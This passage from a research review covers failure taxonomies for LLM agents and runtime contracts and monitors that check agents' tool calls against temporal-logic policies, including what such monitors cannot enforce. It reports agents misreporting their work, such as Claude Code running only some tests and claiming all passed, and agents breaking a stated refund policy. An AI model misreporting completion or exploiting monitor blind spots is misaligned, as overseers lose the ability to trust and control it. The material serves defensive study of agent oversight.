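Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a derived list helps more than MAST. Two coding agents attempted 50 tasks that involved fixing real bugs in open-source software. At checkpoints during each run, the agents had to review their recent work and correct any problems they found. For these reviews, SWE-agent (running GPT-5) used free-text reflection, MAST or the derived list. Claude Code (running Claude Haiku 4.5) used only MAST or the derived list.

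In another experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote a group of agents that solved olympiad mathematics problems. It used diagnoses of failed runs to decide what to change. The researchers varied where those diagnoses came from.

| System | Starting point | Free-text reflection | MAST | Derived list | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 50% | 60% | 68% | 70% | 50 tasks, one run each |
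| Claude Code | 64.0% | – | 67.3% | 70.7% | 50 tasks, three runs each |
| Olympiad mathematics | 84.6% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% | 655 problems, one search per method |

SWE-agent's results with MAST and with the derived list differ by one task in 50, which could easily be luck. The agent solved five more tasks with free-text reflection than with no review, and four more with MAST than with free text. Claude Code succeeded in 106 of 150 attempts with the derived list and 101 with MAST. The mathematics result looks firmer because the 2.4-point lead amounts to 16 problems, but each score comes from a single search, and a second might have found a better or worse design by chance.

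The derived list did better in all three comparisons, so it may well have a small advantage. For transfer, it matters more that MAST also helped two single coding agents, even though researchers built it from groups of agents running on older models. MAST was useful here despite covering Li and colleagues' failures poorly. It raised SWE-agent's score by 18 points, against 20 for the derived list, and Claude Code's by 3.3 points, against 6.7.

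Cemri and colleagues tested more directly whether tailoring matters by giving a system lists made for other domains. On 40 science questions, the system scored 37.8% with its own list, 35.6% with the list for advanced mathematics and 33.3% with the list for competitive programming. The matching list scored highest, but by only one or two questions.

In another test, a judge model picked the best of five attempts at each command-line task. On runs by an agent called Terminus 2, the judge's choices succeeded 73.0% of the time with the matching list of failure codes and 74.2% with the list for olympiad mathematics. The first five codes on the matching list did as well as all 44. The wording of the list hardly mattered because the selection program could drop unhelpful codes and rely on general signs, such as the number of errors in a trace.

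The format of the diagnoses also seems to matter little. Cemri and colleagues gave the program that rewrites agents the same diagnoses either as codes or in ordinary prose. The mathematics system averaged 56.7% with codes and 61.1% with prose, a difference they attribute to chance. They now argue that a derived list is useful mainly because a team can make it once and reuse it for several purposes.

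A list of failure codes can also mislead a model that applies it too rigidly. In a separate experiment, models had to predict whether a run had succeeded. Making them check the codes one by one worsened their predictions on mathematics problems, because they found real mistakes along the way and wrongly predicted that the run had failed.

### The case for common categories

Other researchers have looked for common ground across existing lists. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and other test frameworks. They wrote down every failure category the papers named, more than sixty in all, and merged similar ones until six clusters remained:

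- errors in choosing tools and filling in their arguments
- failures to plan or to satisfy several constraints at once
- worsening performance as tasks get longer
- failures of coordination between agents
- unsafe actions, whether through ambiguous instructions or an attack
- problems with the validity of the benchmarks themselves

The best argument that failure categories carry over between systems is that separate teams arrived at similar ones. For example, one team found seven types of error in tool use and another found four in the use of web services, and the two lists overlap substantially. Any agent that calls tools can choose the wrong one or supply a bad argument, so these errors are unlikely to be limited to one kind of agent.

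But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Albayaydh and colleagues deliberately split and merged categories until each cluster matched a separate stage of an agent's work, with measurement as the last stage. The fit therefore partly results from their choices, and they acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. Only five of the clusters describe what agents do. The researchers also match MAST's groups partly to the cluster on benchmarks, although MAST's verification group is about agents failing to check their own work.

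Researchers also borrow from one another's lists. Bi and colleagues, who divide failures into reasoning, control flow and action, consulted MAST and other lists as well as their own traces. Some of the similarity between published lists must come from people reading the same papers.

Comparing two agents' failures requires a shared set of categories. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, assigns each failed run to one or more of six categories, including output that a program can't parse, invalid tool calls and running out of turns. These categories make sense for almost any agent, but they can leave the cause of a failure unclear. For example, an agent that ran out of turns could have been looping, planning badly or working on a task that was too long.

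### Failures that related agents share

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's failure recurs when the task changes. Their system turns benchmark tasks into new tests, each with a reference solution that must pass. When an agent fails, a language model explains the error and what triggered it. The system then builds "sibling" tasks with the same trigger but different data, subject matter or output format. For example, if an agent calculates a total from a plain-text table but never saves its report, a sibling task might require it to calculate a total from a database and save a report.

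Huang and colleagues had at least three sibling tasks for 94 of the explanations. In 48 of these cases the error never recurred, in 26 it recurred in fewer than two-thirds of the sibling tasks, and in 20 it recurred in at least two-thirds. About half of these explained failures did not carry over even to similar tasks for the same agent. Some explanations may have been wrong, and three tasks are too few to rule out an error the agent makes only occasionally, but these results are a good reason not to treat every failed run as a sign of a general weakness.

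The full study covered 22 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. They produced 1,244 failures in 347 test environments. Huang and colleagues sorted these failures into 565 groups by cause, without fixing the categories beforehand. Most groups (361) contained a single failure, and only 27 contained failures from more than one configuration.

Related configurations shared groups more often. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs that differed only in the model version or only in the harness, and four of these (44%) shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%). This is consistent with some failures coming from a particular model or harness and persisting when the other part changes.

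The evidence that failure categories carry over between systems is thin because it rests on four pairs. One of them shared nothing once Huang and colleagues excluded unfinished runs. All nine pairs started from the same four tasks, which may have made shared failures more likely. Some failures may also come from the test environment instead of the agent. The researchers inspected 20 environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

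The amount of sharing also depends on how similar two failures must be to count as the same. Huang and colleagues found 27 shared groups with their main setting and 13 with a stricter one. On a subset of 961 failures, their strictest setting left none. The rise from 0.14 to 0.50 in the AdaMAST comparison shows the same dependence on detail.

### Broad categories and specific repairs

Broad categories are easy to find and carry over well. Pitre and colleagues measured how many failed debates they needed to see every label on their list. Random samples of 50 contained all the broad categories but only 81% of the 26 most detailed labels. Even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed a detailed label, because a few, such as sycophancy, were extremely rare. A team with few traces can therefore settle its broad categories quickly but will probably miss some specific failures.

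Broad categories give an engineer little to act on. Huang and colleagues sorted the same 961 failures in two ways, using eight fixed categories and their own grouping method. One category, "incomplete", contained 264 failures, which their method divided among 163 groups. In one group, agents kept planning a tool call without making it. In another, they kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file. A harness might fix the first problem by prompting the agent to act and the second by reserving time to write the file.

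Merging too much also makes categories less accurate. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule that kept groups tight, their 505 groups collapsed into 23, one of which held 650 of the 961 failures. The accuracy of a model that assigned new failures to groups, as judged by a second comparison, fell from about 92% to 78%. Splitting too much leaves groups with only one failure, which is no evidence of whether that failure will happen again.

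A list of failures can combine broad categories with codes specific to one system. AdaMAST keeps its three axes fixed and changes the codes within them. Barke and colleagues use the same nine categories in every domain and define them with yes-or-no questions. For instance, if an agent went wrong while carrying out its task, a labeller asks whether the plan was correct, which separates a bad plan from a failure to follow a good one. A team can add a category by writing new questions for it. Teams can then use the broad categories to compare systems and the local codes to guide repairs.

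The coding experiments give some idea of how detailed those local codes should be. In SWE-agent's original runs, a judge named stray material in the patch (the agent's set of changes to the code) as the main failure in 13 runs. Once the agent was checking its work against the derived list, that number fell to zero, while the number of runs in which the main failure was testing only with improvised checks went from 12 to 14. An agent can simply remove stray material, but deciding what counts as proper testing is harder.

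A rarer failure code can be more useful than the most common one. In 61 of 150 Claude Code runs, the agent ran only some of the tests and reported that everything had passed. Of those runs, 41% failed, not much more than the 34% for all runs. The agent changed files unrelated to the bug in only 12 runs, but 11 of them failed. A program could help catch this by listing the files in a patch, but it can't detect "incomplete work" until someone has specified what complete work would be.

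## How a contract for an agent is written

A shop's refund policy might read, "Get approval before making a refund, and never refund more than $42." A person can follow that, but a program can't check it until someone has specified what counts as approval, which action counts as a refund and where to find the amount. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use a similar policy to explain ContrAgent, their system for writing and checking agent contracts as logical formulas. Simpler kinds of contract can express parts of the same policy.

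### Required inputs and outputs

The simplest contract lists what each agent must receive and what it must produce. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, write it as

C = (name, I, O),

where the name identifies a role, I is the set of required inputs (the preconditions) and O is the set of required outputs (the postconditions). They designed it for groups of agents that write software, in which a reviewer must produce a review log, for example. The refund policy might need two roles:

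| Role | Required inputs | Required outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Customer's request, order record | Approval record |
| Refunder | Approval record, order record | Refund receipt |

The refunder can't start without an approval record, so approval comes first. But the contract doesn't limit the refund to $42, so a refunder that pays out $500 and files a receipt still satisfies it.

Even contracts this simple may prevent many failures. Mao and colleagues had a language model count failures in MAST's three groups, with and without their method. On short programming problems, failures fell from 256 to 92 with GPT-4.1 nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek V3. On complete programs they fell from 67 to 29 with DeepSeek V3, but only from 103 to 90 with GPT-4.1 nano. The method also included structured messages and checks between stages of work, so these results don't show how much the contracts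 contributed.

### A contract with five parts

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a fuller contract for companies that run agents, b = (C, I, A, V, G). For the refund policy, it could look like this:

| Part | What it covers | Refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| C: context and preconditions | The caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs | The customer has logged in; the order record and approval status are available |
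| I: input domain | The requests to which the contract applies | Refund requests for existing orders |
| A: acceptable outcomes | Every kind of result that would be correct | An approved refund of at most $42, a refusal with a reason, or a handover to a person |
| V: verdict | How to grade a run | A program checks the approval and the amount; a language model grades the explanation |
| G: operating limits | Time, cost and tool calls, plus absolute security prohibitions | At most 20 tool calls; no card numbers in messages |

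The contract accepts a class of outcomes because more than one can be correct. If a customer asks for $50, for example, the agent could refuse or pass the request to a person. In one of Song's examples, a program has to divide 1,300 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. Any division is acceptable if it adds up to 1,300 and neither site exceeds its capacity, so the test checks those two conditions instead of comparing the result with a single expected answer.

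Song also separates missing evidence from a verified negative. If the approval service doesn't respond, the agent doesn't know whether the refund is approved, and it should say so or hand the case to a person. In a second version of the data-centre example, one site's record was missing. Ordinary code treated the missing record as zero capacity and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence.

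Operating limits can go in a separate file with its own version number, because they may change more often than the required behaviour and several contracts may share them. The shop could then reduce the number of tool calls it allows without having the refund rules approved again. But the $42 limit belongs in the contract itself, because raising it to $50 would change what the agent may do.

Song also keeps tool names and test scripts out of the contract. They go in engineering files that refer to the contract's numbered rules, and the contract never refers to those files. If the shop replaces an agent that calls a refund tool with one that clicks a refund button, the rule can stay the same and only the binding in the engineering files has to change. This arrangement is promising for reusing contracts across kinds of agent, but Song has little evidence of how well it works. The data-centre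 example contains no language model, and Song made up the numbers in the other case study to illustrate the method.

### Tests on single actions

ContrAgent builds contracts from predicates that a program can evaluate without a language model. The ones most useful for refunds are:

| Subject | Predicate | True when |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Call(refund) | The agent calls the refund tool |
| Argument | Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 | The amount in the call is at most 42 |
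| Result | OutHas(approve, "status: granted") | The approval tool's result contains that text |
| Permission | Perm(refunds) | The caller has permission to make refunds |
| Count | Cnt(refund) ≤ 1 | The agent has called the refund tool at most once |

Choosing a predicate involves interpreting the policy. Call(approve) is true when the agent asks for approval, even if the request is denied. A search for the word "granted" would also match "not granted". The predicate in the table avoids both problems if the tool always reports its status in the form shown there.

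### The refund policy as a formula

The policy also concerns the order of actions, which single predicates can't express. Temporal logic adds operators that can. ContrAgent uses a version for finite traces. Each position in a trace is one action by the agent, together with any tool result that action produced.

| Formula | Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X p | Next | p is true at the agent's next action |
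| F p | Eventually | p is true now or at some later action before the run ends |
| G p | Always | p is true now and at every later action |
| p U q | Until | q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every action before that |

Let r mean that the agent calls the refund tool, a that an approval arrives, and m that the amount is at most $42. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the policy becomes

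(¬r U a) ∧ G(r → m).

The formula holds if the agent makes no refund until an approval arrives, an approval does arrive, and every refund is at most $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50, r is true and m is false. The second half of the formula is then false, and no later action can make it true.

The requirement that an approval must arrive comes from the "until" operator, and it may surprise the shop. If a customer only asks about opening hours, the run ends without an approval and breaks the contract. The example that Xiao and colleagues give does require an approval, but for a similar rule elsewhere they use a weaker form that also accepts runs without refunds. With ∨ for "or", it gives

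((¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r) ∧ G(r → m).

The two formulas can be compared on five short runs:

| Run | First formula | Weaker formula |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, then a $30 refund | Kept | Kept |
| A $30 refund, then approval | Broken | Broken |
| Approval, then a $50 refund | Broken | Broken |
| A question about opening hours, no refund | Broken | Kept |
| Approval, then two $42 refunds | Kept | Kept |

The last run pays out $84 on one approval. The original sentence leaves unclear whether $42 is the limit for each refund or for all of them together, so someone at the shop has to decide. Adding G(Cnt(refund) ≤ 1) would allow only one refund per run. Alternatively, each approval could be valid only once. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) does this with customers' confirmations in its system for turning policies into rules, so an agent that retries a failed action has to ask again. Neither formula connects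 the approval to a particular customer, although ContrAgent has a predicate that compares an argument with a stored value.

### Telling a failed environment from a failed agent

A full ContrAgent contract has two formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G (not the "always" operator). The assumption covers what the agent's surroundings must supply, including tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. A run satisfies the contract if A → G is true, so the agent must meet the guarantee only when the assumption holds.

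Suppose the shop adds a duty to pay every approved refund. The agent can't do this if the payment service is down, so the contract assumes that the service never returns an error. At the end of a run, ContrAgent gives one of three verdicts:

| Payment service | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Pays the approved refund | ACTIVE: nobody has broken the contract |
| Works | Never pays | FAIL: the agent has broken its guarantee |
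| Returns an error | Never pays | IDLE: the assumption is false, so the agent isn't at fault |

This makes the distinction that Li and colleagues' labellers made by hand, but only if the contract's author chooses the assumption well. The refund tool returns an error both during an outage and when the agent invents an order number, so the predicate has to distinguish an outage from a rejected request.

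If a contract's assumption is false, no breach of that contract counts as a failure. If the $42 limit and the duty to pay were in the same contract, an agent that refunded $500 during an outage would get IDLE instead of FAIL. Under ContrAgent's definitions, the final verdict would be IDLE even if the outage came after the overpayment. Prohibitions are therefore safer in a separate contract whose assumption is always true, as in Xiao and colleagues' refund example.

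### Drafting and reviewing formulas

Few shop managers can write temporal logic, so ContrAgent drafts the formulas from English sentences in two steps. A language model first turns each sentence into a formula with placeholders, such as ((¬P1 U P2) ∨ G ¬P1) ∧ G(P1 → P3). An ordinary program then replaces each placeholder with a predicate from the fixed list, for example P1 with Call(refund). Finally, the system translates the formula back into English for a person to review.

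*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar review for systems that control machines. Its program translates formulas back into English with fixed grammatical rules, and the user has to confirm the result before the system acts on it. The English follows the formula closely but isn't necessarily easy to understand. The first half of the strict refund formula would read roughly "no refund holds until approval holds", and a manager could easily confirm that without noticing that it makes approval compulsory. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that researchers as well as students make mistakes with temporal logic, most often when translating English into formulas.

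A program can do part of the review. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a language model turn a rule into a formula, translate the formula back into English and turn that English into a second formula. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After the same model located and repaired faulty steps, this rose to 79% to 86%.

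A match suggests that the formula is right but doesn't prove it. If the first formula omits the approval rule, the English version will mention only the $42 limit, and the second formula will match the first. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the law and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were also faithful, so many of the failures were false alarms. Exceptions and conditional limits were among the hardest rules to repair. A refund limit of "$42, or $100 for members" is an example of both.

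### Finding clauses that conflict

A contract can also contain clauses that no agent could satisfy together. Suppose the shop promises a full refund for items that arrive broken, and a customer's broken lamp cost $60. There are now three clauses:

1. Every refund is for at most $42.
2. The agent makes no refund before approval.
3. Assuming that a customer reports a broken lamp, the agent makes a refund of at least $60.

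ContrAgent tests whether any run could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees. It treats "at most 42" and "at least 60" as separate predicates and adds the fact that no amount can satisfy both. Clauses 1 and 2 are compatible, and so are 2 and 3, because the agent could get approval and then refund $60. Clauses 1 and 3 form a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of clauses that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. ContrAgent reports the pair, and the shop has to decide which clause to change or remove.

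How an author writes a clause affects whether this test works. Clause 3 could instead have no assumption and a guarantee that whenever a customer reports a broken lamp, the agent eventually refunds at least $60. A run in which nobody reports a broken lamp would then satisfy all three clauses, so ContrAgent would find no conflict. The shop would discover the conflict only when a customer reported a broken lamp.

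Rules can also block each other, as in "no approval before an identity check" and "no identity check before approval". An agent that does nothing satisfies both, so a test for contradictions doesn't detect the problem. NOMOS checks whether a single rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it, but Yu and colleagues found that two rules could block each other's tools and still load without a warning.

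### What the predicates can't express

ContrAgent's predicates can match text but can't check whether it is true. A clause could forbid any message containing "refunded" unless a refund has succeeded, but it would miss the agent that told its customer the money was on its way, because that message uses different words. Tone is just as hard to capture, since a rude refusal need not contain any particular word.

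Some rules depend on facts that exist only in a database. If a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, a monitor needs the delivery date, which isn't in the trace unless the agent looks it up or the harness supplies it. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for a customer-service benchmark with 37 rules they could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that depended on the database. A clause could require the agent to look up the order before making a refund, but the agent could still apply the date incorrectly.

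Song's contracts can cover tone and the quality of an explanation because a language model does part of the grading. But a model grader may give different verdicts on the same run, or share the agent's blind spots. Song therefore uses ordinary programs for every safety and permission rule. If the model can't reach a verdict on a safety rule, the run fails.

### Contracts that misstate the policy

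Formal tools check the formula they receive, and that formula may not match the policy. If someone writes a refund limit as "at least 42" instead of "at most 42", the contract is still valid and free of contradictions, but it forbids small refunds and allows large ones. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) uses a reversed inequality to make the same point. The solver correctly reports that both versions can be satisfied.

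*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a specification from a policy, such as a refund rule, then writes a checking program and a proof that the program follows the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy, so a person still has to check that.

Language models make such mistakes often. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six models to translate 15 real software requirements, five times each. The models got 63% to 83% right on the first attempt. The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. In a typical error, the formula allowed the override when neither condition applied but didn't forbid it when one did. The same error in the refund policy would be "If a refund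 is approved and at most $42, allow it," which sounds like the policy but doesn't forbid a refund of $500. This error is especially worrying for agents because policies often contain permissions with exceptions.

Longer formulas are harder to write correctly. Bayat and colleagues tested models on 5,900 English descriptions of randomly generated formulas, most of them probably much stranger than a shop's policy. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% to 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 63% to 67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Part of the difficulty lay in the English, since success rates rose by about ten percentage points after people corrected 29% of the reworded descriptions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for this kind of translation, produced formulas that were well-formed, and so acceptable to a computer, 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

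Yu and colleagues used policies for agents, which these three tests did not. They ran an open model with 26 billion parameters five times each on an airline's policy and a retailer's policy, which produced 79 and 53 draft rules respectively, many of them duplicates. A program then found that 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts could not work as written. One draft turned "authenticate the user first" into a ban on every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

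That program checks whether a rule can work, but not whether it matches the policy. In a telecoms policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded runs in which the agent had succeeded, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. This method can catch a rule that forbids too much, but it would miss one that allows too much, because that rule would block nothing in those runs.

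To catch both kinds of error, authors also need examples of runs that the contract should reject. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a security system for agents' tools, recommends having independent authors write test scenarios and deliberately changing the rules to check whether the tests detect the changes. For the refund policy, the five short runs compared earlier would be a good start. If the inequality were reversed, the contract would reject the approved $30 refund and accept the $50 one, and a manager could spot the mistake without reading a formula.

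## How contracts are checked and enforced while an agent runs

A monitor can use the same contract to grade a finished trace or to intercept each tool call and check it before the tool runs. Only a check before the call can prevent harm, but at that point nobody knows how the run will end.

### One tool call through the monitor

Suppose the shop's agent has obtained an approval and now proposes a refund of $50. The shop uses the weaker of the two refund formulas, which forbids refunds before approval and refunds above $42 but accepts runs without any refund. In ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, the call goes through these steps:

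1. The harness passes the proposed call to the monitor before running it.
2. The monitor evaluates the predicates. "The agent calls the refund tool" is true, and "the amount is at most $42" is false.
3. The monitor feeds these values to an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of several states and changes state according to what it reads.
4. If the call would break the contract beyond repair, the monitor rejects it and removes it from its record of the run. Otherwise the harness runs the tool.
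5. After a rejection, the monitor blocks the call, redirects the agent to a safer action or asks a human, depending on what the contract's author chose.
6. The model receives a message with the name of the contract, the reason and, where possible, what to do next. If the agent had tried to make a refund too early, for example, the message could tell it to get approval first.

An automaton for the refund policy needs only three states:

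| Current state | What happens | New state |
|---|---|---|
| No approval yet | The agent proposes a refund of any amount | Broken |
| No approval yet | An approval arrives | Approved |
| Approved | The agent proposes a refund of at most $42 | Approved |
| Approved | The agent proposes a refund of more than $42 | Broken |

Any other action leaves the state unchanged. The monitor needs to store only the current state, so it never has to reread the trace.

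ContrAgent gets the same effect by rewriting the formula as the run proceeds. The formula starts as the whole policy. When an approval arrives, the first half is permanently satisfied and only the $42 limit remains. A $50 refund then reduces the formula to "false". The time a check takes depends on the contracts, not on the length of the run. On a laptop with up to 65 contracts loaded, the median check took between 0.1 and 0.6 milliseconds per call.

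Rewriting can be slow to show that a contract can no longer be satisfied. For example, the remaining formula might require the agent to make a refund eventually and also never to make one. No action could satisfy both requirements, but the formula might not simplify to "false" straight away. If it doesn't, ContrAgent would report the breach later than it could have.

The monitor also checks each result before the agent sees it, and can withhold one that violates an assumption. It can't undo what the tool has already done, so it has to check the amount before the tool issues the refund.

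### Prohibitions and duties

As with safety and liveness properties, a monitor can report a broken prohibition at once, but it can't report a duty as unmet while the agent could still perform it. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every refund. If it makes a refund and then looks up another order, the contract stays ACTIVE, which during a run can mean that a duty is outstanding.

When the session ends, ContrAgent lists the outstanding duties and asks the agent to perform them. If the agent still doesn't send the confirmation, the verdict becomes FAIL.

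An author can get this verdict earlier by requiring the confirmation to be the agent's next action. ContrAgent then tells the agent what it has to do and rejects anything else. But the agent can still stop without sending the confirmation, and the monitor can't make it write a good one.

### What a monitor can enforce

This limit applies to far more than agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered every mechanism that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would violate a policy. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, the kind that he and Alpern had defined formally 15 years earlier. The argument has three parts:

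- The monitor sees a single run, so the policy must judge each run on its own.
- The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, it has to halt the program even if later steps might have put things right, because the program might stop before reaching them. An unacceptable beginning must therefore have no acceptable continuation.
- The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps, so every unacceptable run must have an unacceptable beginning.

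Together these conditions describe a safety property.

The first condition rules out some policies that sound like simple prohibitions, such as a rule that an agent's replies must reveal nothing about a customer's medical history. A reply reveals something if it would have been different had the history been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. It can enforce only a stricter substitute. Schneider's example is a two-state automaton that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. This rule prevents leaks through messages, but it also blocks every harmless message after the read.

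Making a policy stricter never causes a breach of the original one, so a monitor's safety record means little unless we also know how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. Several monitors of this kind can run side by side and enforce all their policies at once, so an organisation can add a contract without rewriting the others.

A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login within three minutes of a failed one" by refusing logins for three minutes after each failure. It can't enforce "every request must be met within three minutes", because it can neither meet the request nor stop the clock. Similarly, if a shop promises to pay refunds within a day, a monitor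 can record a missed deadline, but it can't get the customer paid by halting the agent.

*Edit Automata* analyses more powerful monitors, which can halt a program, suppress its actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor can enforce some duties by carrying them out itself. For example, it could send the refund confirmation. This works for a standard message, but not for finding out why a customer's phone has no signal.

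### Where other systems check

ContrAgent checks finished tool calls against temporal formulas. Four other systems check at different points or in different ways.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses event rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply before every bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a relative and, if not, require the user's confirmation. Rules can apply before an action, after its result or when the agent finishes. The response can be to stop, consult the user, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

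*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. If the part written so far would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and makes the model write something else. This requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which companies don't fully expose for commercial models. With those models, Agent-C waits for the whole call and asks for another if it breaks a rule.

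Agent-C can also consult the tools' data. In one test, a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account, but the shop's policy allowed only the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though the policy was in its prompt. With Agent-C, which looked up how the customer had paid, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a policy into a short program with preconditions and postconditions. Before the agent starts, a verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies these conditions, in the sense that Hoare introduced. The program then checks each action during the run.

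*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, formerly called Pro2Guard, that tries to predict violations. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. From past runs, the system learns how often the robot moves from one situation to another, such as from "in the kitchen, stove on" to "outside the kitchen, stove on". It uses these frequencies to estimate the probability that the run will stay safe. If the estimate is 86% and the owner requires 90%, the system adds a warning to the robot's prompt while there is still time to turn off the stove.

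| System | When it checks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | At chosen events, such as just before an action | Caught over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent and stopped every hazardous task in a household-robot test |
| Agent-C | While the model writes a tool call | Raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 |
| VeriGuard | Before each action, using code verified in advance | Cut average attack success from 50–64% to 0% for four models |
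| Pro2Guard | Throughout the run, by estimating future risk | Cut unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, while keeping 80% of their task completion |

These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. AgentSpec's table for the coding agent shows that its rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run a program, or 79%. The figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the fault the test had asked for. The researchers let 58 of the flagged programs run after inspection showed they were harmless. The household robots completed slightly fewer safe tasks with AgentSpec (54%) than without it (59%).

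Agent-C's 100% follows from its design, because it never runs a call that breaks one of its formulas. The agents also completed more tasks within the policy, which is a more informative result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 75.2%, and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%.

VeriGuard's proof covers the program but not the accuracy of its inputs. During a run, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the program's arguments, such as the recipients of an email. If the model misses a recipient, the verified program will work from an incomplete list, and its result may be wrong for the actual email.

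Pro2Guard's predictions depend on future runs resembling those it learned from. A stricter version that halts the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but with a larger drop in completed tasks. In driving simulations, Pro2Guard issued warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting that raised no false alarms. That test used driving software without a language model, and each prediction model was learned from only 30 runs, far fewer than a formal guarantee would require.

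### What to do after a violation

Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding to a violation. They ran agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash through four kinds of attack, including prompt injection, and averaged the results:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop the tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
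| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the tool call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

ContrAgent blocks forbidden actions and also sends the agent an explanation. This seems like a good choice, because an explanation helps the agent find a permitted way to finish its task but doesn't prevent the forbidden action on its own.

In this test, a language model that simply judged whether each action complied with the policy also reduced successful attacks to zero, but the agents then completed only 40.2% of their tasks, against 63.3% with VeriGuard. Detecting the attacks was easier than blocking only the harmful part of a task.

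### Evidence that the work is done

Blocking harmful actions does not stop an agent from claiming to have finished work it never did. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the harness accept a task as complete only when the trace contains evidence that a program can check.

They distinguish hard evidence from soft evidence. Evidence is hard if a program can test it without trusting the model, like the result of rerunning a test suite or looking up a court case in a database. The model's own statement that the tests passed is soft, and so is its written reasoning. For a bug fix, the harness would require four things:

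- the exact changes to the files
- a record of the command that ran the developers' tests
- the output of those tests
- an identifier that ties the tested code to the submitted code

Each entry in the trace also carries a hash, calculated from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If somebody later alters an entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match. This protects the record only after the harness has written it. If an agent gives the harness a false test result, the chain will preserve the false result. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) addresses this problem in a testing system by collecting evidence only from channels that agents can't manipulate and hiding the checkpoints from the agents until the run ends.

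Requiring evidence also makes some duties easier to enforce. The duty "run the tests" becomes the prohibition "do not submit before the tests pass", which a monitor can enforce when the agent tries to finish. For the refund agent, the rule could forbid telling a customer that a refund is complete until the payment service has issued a receipt. The agent may still fail to make the refund, but the harness won't record the task as done.

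Most agents already record information that could be used to check contracts. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 captured the output of tools and nine captured changes to files. Only two documented a rule that work must pass a check before submission: GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies largely on the developers' automatic tests, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark and not a product.

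They also judged that a well-designed harness could have fully prevented 40 of 52 publicly reported incidents. These judgements are hypothetical and come from people arguing for such harnesses, so they mainly show that the idea applies to many kinds of incident.

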